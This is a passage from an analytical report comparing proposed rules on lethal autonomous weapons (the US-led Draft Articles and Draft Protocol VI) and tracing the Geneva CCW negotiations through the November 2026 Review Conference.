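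The sponsors almost certainly meant "or". When they presented the draft, the Philippine Mission to the UN in Geneva (2022) announced a ban on autonomous weapons that humans cannot control and added that it "also covers" those that do not comply with IHL. In their 2024 submission, the sponsors called for rules on weapons "without meaningful human control or in the absence of compliance with international law".

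The 2023 revision seems to have fixed the problem. In their summary, its sponsors describe a prohibition on weapons that people cannot use with meaningful human control, with no second condition, and say that they improved this wording after the March 2023 debate. The summary is weaker evidence than the article itself, but nothing in it suggests that the double test survived. The new prohibition also covers some weapons that are hard to understand. A stray double negative garbles that part of the summary, but Costa Rica's own submission plainly calls for a ban on systems with functions that people cannot predict, explain, anticipate, understand or track.

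Even in 2022 the flaw was less serious than it looks, because another section of Article 3 requires states to take measures to keep any weapon with autonomy under meaningful human control. The owner of the unsupervised gun would violate that duty without violating the ban. Still, the Draft Articles prohibit only what IHL already prohibits, while the revised protocol would ban any weapon that nobody could properly control, even if someone could use it in full compliance with IHL. The 2022 wording obscured this difference.

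### The loitering munition under Draft Protocol VI

The hypothetical munition described earlier searches a 10 km by 10 km square for armoured vehicles for two hours. Under the Draft Articles, a commander could launch it without a radio link after judging it reliable enough and the expected civilian harm not excessive. Draft Protocol VI would almost certainly prohibit this, because without a link nobody could supervise the munition or abort its dive. A timer that disarms it after two hours would limit the damage, but an operator who saw it turning towards a lorry still couldn't stop it.

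The two versions differ on whether the munition would be a prohibited weapon or merely one that the state had failed to control. Under the 2022 text, a lawyer seeking to show that it was prohibited would also have to show that its use breached IHL or public conscience. The draft gives the example of systems that cannot distinguish between civilians, enemy combatants and combatants *hors de combat* (those who have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight). The munition recognises vehicles but detects nothing about their crews, so it would arguably fail this test. The army might answer that the commander had already made the distinction by choosing a place where no one was likely to surrender. Under the 2023 revision, as its sponsors summarise it, the lack of control would be enough to make the munition a prohibited weapon, and the army could not even keep it in storage.

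With a video link and an abort command, the same munition would have a good chance of passing. If an alert operator stopped nine out of ten mistaken dives, the chance of attacking a lorry would fall from about 18 percent to about 2 percent. This large reduction depends on the operator having enough time and attention. One person watching twelve munitions might stop far fewer mistaken dives, and jamming could cut the link. The protocol requires supervision to be effective but does not specify how many weapons one operator may supervise, just as the Draft Articles give no figure for reliability.

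The requirement that people be able to explain the weapon could be harder to meet. A strict reading of the 2023 prohibition would ban a weapon that people can predict statistically but cannot explain, even if it had a perfect video link. A looser reading would require people to understand only how the whole system behaves. Which reading applies could determine whether most weapons that rely on machine learning are legal.

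If the munition passed review, the state would still have to enter it in a register, protect it against hacking and theft, and review it again if it learned new behaviour that changed its effects. The state would also have to report each year on its compliance with the protocol.

### The dispute over legal form

The disagreement over whether to make new law predates both texts. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, writes that long-time observers of the 2023 sessions felt déjà vu because the GGE repeated its past disputes over binding rules and definitions.

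The United States considers existing IHL sufficient once states spell out how it applies. In the 2024 United Nations report, Canada accepted a binding instrument as one option but said it was unclear what gaps in existing law the instrument would fill, and so what it would contain.

In March 2023, according to Acheson, Palestine's delegation pointed out that virtually every state present considered qualities such as predictability, explainability and traceability important, yet IHL codifies none of them, because autonomy was not an issue when it was written. The argument is strongest for explainability. Existing law already requires some predictability, since a commander who cannot predict a weapon's effects cannot weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and Article 1 of the Draft Articles reflects this. It is much harder to derive from the rule on proportionality a duty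 to buy only software whose errors an engineer can explain.

Despite its stricter reading of existing law, the ICRC argues in its 2026 paper that a new instrument must prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It cites the protocol on blinding lasers and the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on certain exploding bullets as precedents for banning a weapon before armies used it widely. Human Rights Watch records that Austria called in 2021 for clear binding rules to avoid legal insecurity, because states disagree about the limits that the law already sets. The Draft Articles arguably reduce this uncertainty too, but they create no obligation, so a state that accepted them could later return to its own interpretation.

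The spread of weapons is another answer to Canada's question. IHL mainly regulates how parties fight, so a text that only restates it does little for a country worried about who might acquire these weapons. Costa Rica, which describes itself as neutral and unarmed, fears that criminal groups could use them to protect drug shipments, control territory and attack the police. Draft Protocol VI's bans on acquisition and transfer, and its duties to guard against theft and diversion, address that fear directly, at least where the weapons are prohibited or come from a state that has joined the protocol.

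The case for Draft Protocol VI is also moral. The Philippine ambassador, Evan Garcia, presented the draft as a way to stop machines from taking over life-and-death decisions or "reducing humans to mere data sets". In 2024 its sponsors argued that existing IHL does not answer all the humanitarian, legal and ethical questions, and that a person must be able to make moral as well as legal judgements about an attack. They want negotiators to draw also on human rights law, criminal law, and rules on the arms trade and the environment. A text that only clarifies IHL cannot meet these concerns, however well it is drafted. Canada's question about legal gaps does not refute the moral premise, though someone who thinks a war crime is equally bad whether a soldier or a machine makes the error may not share it.

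Canada also argues that states could adopt voluntary guidelines now and pursue a treaty after agreeing on definitions. This is legally correct, since nothing in the Draft Articles prevents a state from accepting stricter rules later, but the condition about definitions is weak. Both the Draft Articles and Draft Protocol VI define autonomous weapons in a single sentence and go straight on to rules, and the Draft Articles specify that their definition is without prejudice to others. The US-led sponsors' own text therefore suggests that states can start drafting before they settle on a final definition. Acheson suspects deliberate delay and adds that Canada's government had a mandate to support a ban. Delay is not the only possible motive, however, since China also wants definitions first, but as a basis for negotiating a binding instrument.

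Stop Killer Robots took the March 2023 discussions as evidence that progress towards a treaty was possible. Acheson was less hopeful, calling the proposals of Canada and other "middle-ground" states half-measures and arguing that legal reviews, field tests and operator training do not change the fact that weapons exist to kill. This objection would also count against Draft Protocol VI, which also relies on reviews and permits autonomous weapons under human control.

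The best practical case for a voluntary text is that it might influence the armies that have these weapons, because countries with large autonomous weapons programmes could stay out of a treaty. But supporters of a treaty have reason to doubt that those countries would be restrained by guidance that states don't even pledge to follow. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark's AutoNorms project, whom Acheson quotes, also warn that as armies adopt more autonomous technology, a norm of diminished human control may spread without any state having openly agreed to it.

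Palestine tried to move the March 2023 debate beyond national interest. It asked delegates to choose rules as if they did not know whether they represented a large or small country, an arms producer or an importer, or a state at war or at peace. The United States answered that states should "trust the process", in which every delegation naturally brings a different perspective. Acheson replied that most states had trusted the process for ten years while a small minority blocked what the majority wanted.

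Treaty supporters did not insist on negotiating within the CCW. In November 2023 Costa Rica, speaking for a group of Latin American, Caribbean and European states, called a CCW protocol one way to reach a binding instrument, as Reaching Critical Will reports. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) was still urging states to approve a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

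## How the proposal fared in the Geneva talks

### The report of May 2023

The GGE had both the Draft Articles and Draft Protocol VI before it when it reconvened on 15 May 2023 to write its report for the year. Moyes (2023) recalls in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* that, on the last day, the meeting ejected observer states, international organisations and campaigners at Russia's insistence.

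The report lists both proposals in an annex but does not attribute any conclusion to either. The GGE agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that they cannot use in compliance with IHL (Groupe d'experts gouvernementaux, 2023, French edition). States also need to keep control over these weapons to comply with the law. Where necessary, they should limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of operation, and train and instruct operators. The report also calls for legal review of new weapons.

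The report's prohibition has much the same high threshold as Article 1 of the Draft Articles, but it covers only use, and the report has no equivalent of Article 1's three bans on design. The report's four limits closely match those in Article 1, which says developers should consider design features that set such limits. The report instead recommends that states impose them, though only "where necessary". Both the report and Article 6 cover training. The report has none of the guidance in Articles 2 to 5 on relying on a weapon and planning an attack. It goes further on control, for which the Draft Articles have no separate requirement, but it does not specify that the control must be human.

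The matching limits do not prove that the US-led group supplied the wording. The revised Draft Protocol VI listed the same four limits, and the ICRC also wants limits on targets, area and time.

The prohibition "adds nothing to existing legal frameworks", according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2023). It does not stop anyone from developing a weapon that is unlawful by design, and it gives no guidance on which weapons could never comply with IHL. Arguably it also misses weapons that are unlawful only in some circumstances. The ICRC considered the four limits important, but noted that armies generally observe them already and that the limits need more detail to constrain anyone. It also regretted that the GGE had not agreed on two widely supported passages from the chair's draft. One described autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention,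 and the other required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, understandable, explainable and traceable.

Moyes, writing for Article 36, calls the prohibition circular and suspects that Russia and the United States conceded just enough to stop other states from starting talks elsewhere. That suspicion is a guess about their motives. The United States had proposed almost the same limits two months earlier, so it had reason to accept them regardless of what it thought about talks elsewhere.

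### From the rolling text to the agreed elements

In November 2023 the parties gave the GGE the more specific task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The new chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, introduced the rolling text in 2024 and kept revising it. In a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he later described it as a synthesis of states' proposals and the group's earlier work. The Draft Articles were among those proposals, but he did not credit them or any other single paper.

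GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, had five parts, from a definition to accountability. The GGE agreed on a final set of elements on 4 September 2026, after further changes in the last week. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, summarises these elements, and delegates described them in the September debate.

| | Draft Articles (2023) | Rolling text (December 2025) | Agreed elements (September 2026) |
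|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force | Can identify, select and engage a target; may also injure or destroy objects | Can identify, select and engage targets and cause death; exception where people choose the specific targets and the timing |
| Weapons that could never comply with IHL | Prohibited; three bans on design | Use prohibited; states also refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them | General principles of IHL; weaker wording on prohibitions |
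| Weapons with unpredictable effects | Development allowed only if users can anticipate and control the effects | Use prohibited | Prohibition dropped |
| Human control | No separate requirement | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Bias | Developers should consider ways to reduce it | States should prevent and mitigate it as much as possible | Measures against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias |
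| Accountability | Training, clear controls and investigations recommended | Training and clear controls recommended; investigations compulsory | Responsibility cannot pass to machines |

The definitions share the verbs "identify, select and engage". Acheson (2026) explains in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair put "identify" back into the rolling text in December 2025, and that some observers worried the word would narrow the definition. A state might argue, for instance, that its weapon was not autonomous because an operator had already specified what its targets look like. The chair therefore added that setting the parameters of a target does not take a weapon outside the definition.

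The September version makes a finer distinction, which the chair explains in a United Nations transcript of the last day. A weapon still counts if people give it a class of targets and it finds the objects within that class. The exception is for a specific group, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. The invented munition described earlier would therefore count if the army sent it to look for armoured vehicles, but apparently not if the commander had picked out one column and set the time of the attack. The chair also recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. This is hard to reconcile with an exception that depends on how people use the weapon, and states may well disagree about it. The Draft Articles have no such exception. Their Article 3 covers autonomous weapons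 aimed at "specific or potential targets", so the September definition is arguably narrower.

The rolling text went beyond the Draft Articles on prohibitions. Much as under Draft Protocol VI, states could not make or transfer weapons that could never comply with IHL. They could keep only the minimum number of these weapons needed for training and developing countermeasures. Acheson reports that some participants called this exception a loophole. The chair had adapted it from the treaty that bans cluster munitions outright. The rolling text also turned Article 1's condition on development into a ban on using any autonomous weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. However, it has no direct counterpart to Article 1's bans on weapons designed to cause invariably excessive harm or to carry out attacks for which nobody would be responsible.

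The ban on unpredictable weapons was dropped before September. Brazil complained that the GGE had failed to recognise the ban even though it derives from existing IHL. The agreed elements seem weaker on this point than the Draft Articles, which at least contain the condition on development. Some of the idea survived, since the chair mentioned a requirement that people be able to understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect. 日本時事新聞 reports the ICRC's view that the group could not agree on the substance of prohibitions and restrictions and only confirmed general principles.

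Brazil also said that references to reliability, predictability and traceability had appeared in every previous version. But the December 2025 text contains none of these words, and observers were asking for their return in January. Belgium had warned delegates in March against a "consensus spree" of deleting paragraphs, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). Austria attributed the last-minute changes to "a few delegations" without naming them.

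On human control, the rolling text again went further than the Draft Articles. It made human judgement and control a condition of compliance with the law and recommended ways to secure it. These include limits on targets, time, area and the number of engagements, a way to deactivate the weapon, and a guarantee that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission. The Draft Articles suggest several similar measures but contain no general requirement for human judgement and control.

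In September the United States, Brazil and Türkiye referred to the agreed concept as "control and human judgment". In this order, "human" need only apply to "judgment", the term the United States has long preferred. Peru still spoke of human control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct control. Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on applying judgement and control.

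The rolling text is closest to the Draft Articles in its provisions on accountability. Like Article 6, it recommends understandable controls, guidance for personnel, and training on what the weapon can and cannot do. But it uses "must" for investigating incidents, where Article 6 uses "should". The difference may be small in practice. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said that each "must" in the September text reflects only obligations that a state already has, much as Article 7 provides for the Draft Articles. Mexico had wanted more on traceability and accountability, and firmer provisions on preventing bias.

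The most detailed part of the Draft Articles is largely missing from the rolling text, which has no standard of good faith and due diligence for relying on a weapon, no list of factors for judging proportionality, and no suggestion that an autonomous weapon could itself be a precaution. It simply requires that any use comply with IHL, including distinction, proportionality and precautions. The United States told the September meeting that the group needed more time to spell out how existing rules apply to the use of these weapons, which is the purpose of Articles 2 to 5.

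### Where the sponsors stood

In November 2025, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted a paper describing the rolling text as a sufficient basis for negotiations, on behalf of 42 High Contracting Parties, with two observer states. None of the eleven sponsors of the Draft Articles joined the paper, but twelve of the fourteen states that UNODA lists as sponsors of the revised Draft Protocol VI did, as did France and Germany.

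Staying out did not necessarily mean opposing the rolling text. In its own paper for the same meeting, the United Kingdom (2025) credited the text with much of the group's recent progress. The original six sponsors also took a large part in the work on it. Each spoke at least five times in the formal debate in March 2026, according to figures in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the following September, the organisation counted 76 states that supported negotiating on the basis of the text, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

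A week after the GGE adopted its elements, the parties met to prepare the Review Conference. The United States, Britain, South Korea and Japan welcomed the GGE's result, but none mentioned the Draft Articles in the debate on autonomous weapons or asked for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States wanted a mandate of several years, more sessions each year, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also suggested that states voluntarily exchange information on how they implement IHL. Britain wanted a mandate that would build on the elements and attract broad support. South Korea stressed the need to include all major states, and Japan called for rules that could command consensus.

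They each wanted to keep the work inside the CCW and move only as far as consensus allowed. Russia, which is not a sponsor, took a harder line and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. Austria argued in the same debate that another mandate merely to deliberate would not resolve the outstanding issues.

On 29 October 2026, a UN General Assembly committee in New York voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The resolution received 163 votes in favour and five against, with nine abstentions (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States was the only one of the eleven sponsors of the Draft Articles to vote against it. The other votes against came from Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. But the quoted passage does not specify a binding instrument,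 so a government could accept it and still prefer a voluntary text. Japan, for example, had told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding provisions.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Two proposals for a new protocol had been put forward before the Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the GGE to negotiate a draft within a year (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on new protocols, proposed two years in his role as chair. Peru's own delegation, although a sponsor of Draft Protocol VI, had been more cautious in September, asking for a mandate that was ambitious but balanced enough to attract broad support.

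The United States answered with a working paper dated 4 November.

| | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Conference decision | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

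According to 日本時事新聞, the United States argued that states could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also repeated its arguments that autonomy can protect civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits.

A voluntary text would not necessarily be quicker than a binding protocol. If the parties adopted a protocol in November 2028 and twenty states accepted it within six months, it would take effect in November 2029, before the American deadline for a first version of the voluntary text. That would be unusually fast, and the protocol would bind only the states that joined.

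The paper also marked a change in the American position. In 2022 the US delegation had insisted that form should follow function, but now it wanted the parties to decide on a non-binding form before the GGE had drafted the instrument.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to 日本時事新聞, the conference instructed the GGE in its final document to draw up an instrument by consensus "without prejudging its nature". The group will consider how existing IHL applies to autonomous weapons, which measures would help states comply, and whether states need to codify and develop the law. It will then recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

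The first two tasks are close to the aims of the Draft Articles, while the third leaves room for the treaty that the sponsors of Draft Protocol VI want. Neither side conceded the main point. The GGE must agree on its recommendation by consensus, so the United States or any other party can still block a proposal for a protocol in 2028.

Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward". The mandate does move the GGE from listing elements to drafting an instrument. Stop Killer Robots considered it the lowest common denominator, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument.

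The conference also endorsed the September elements, so the GGE will start from them when it meets on 1 March 2027.
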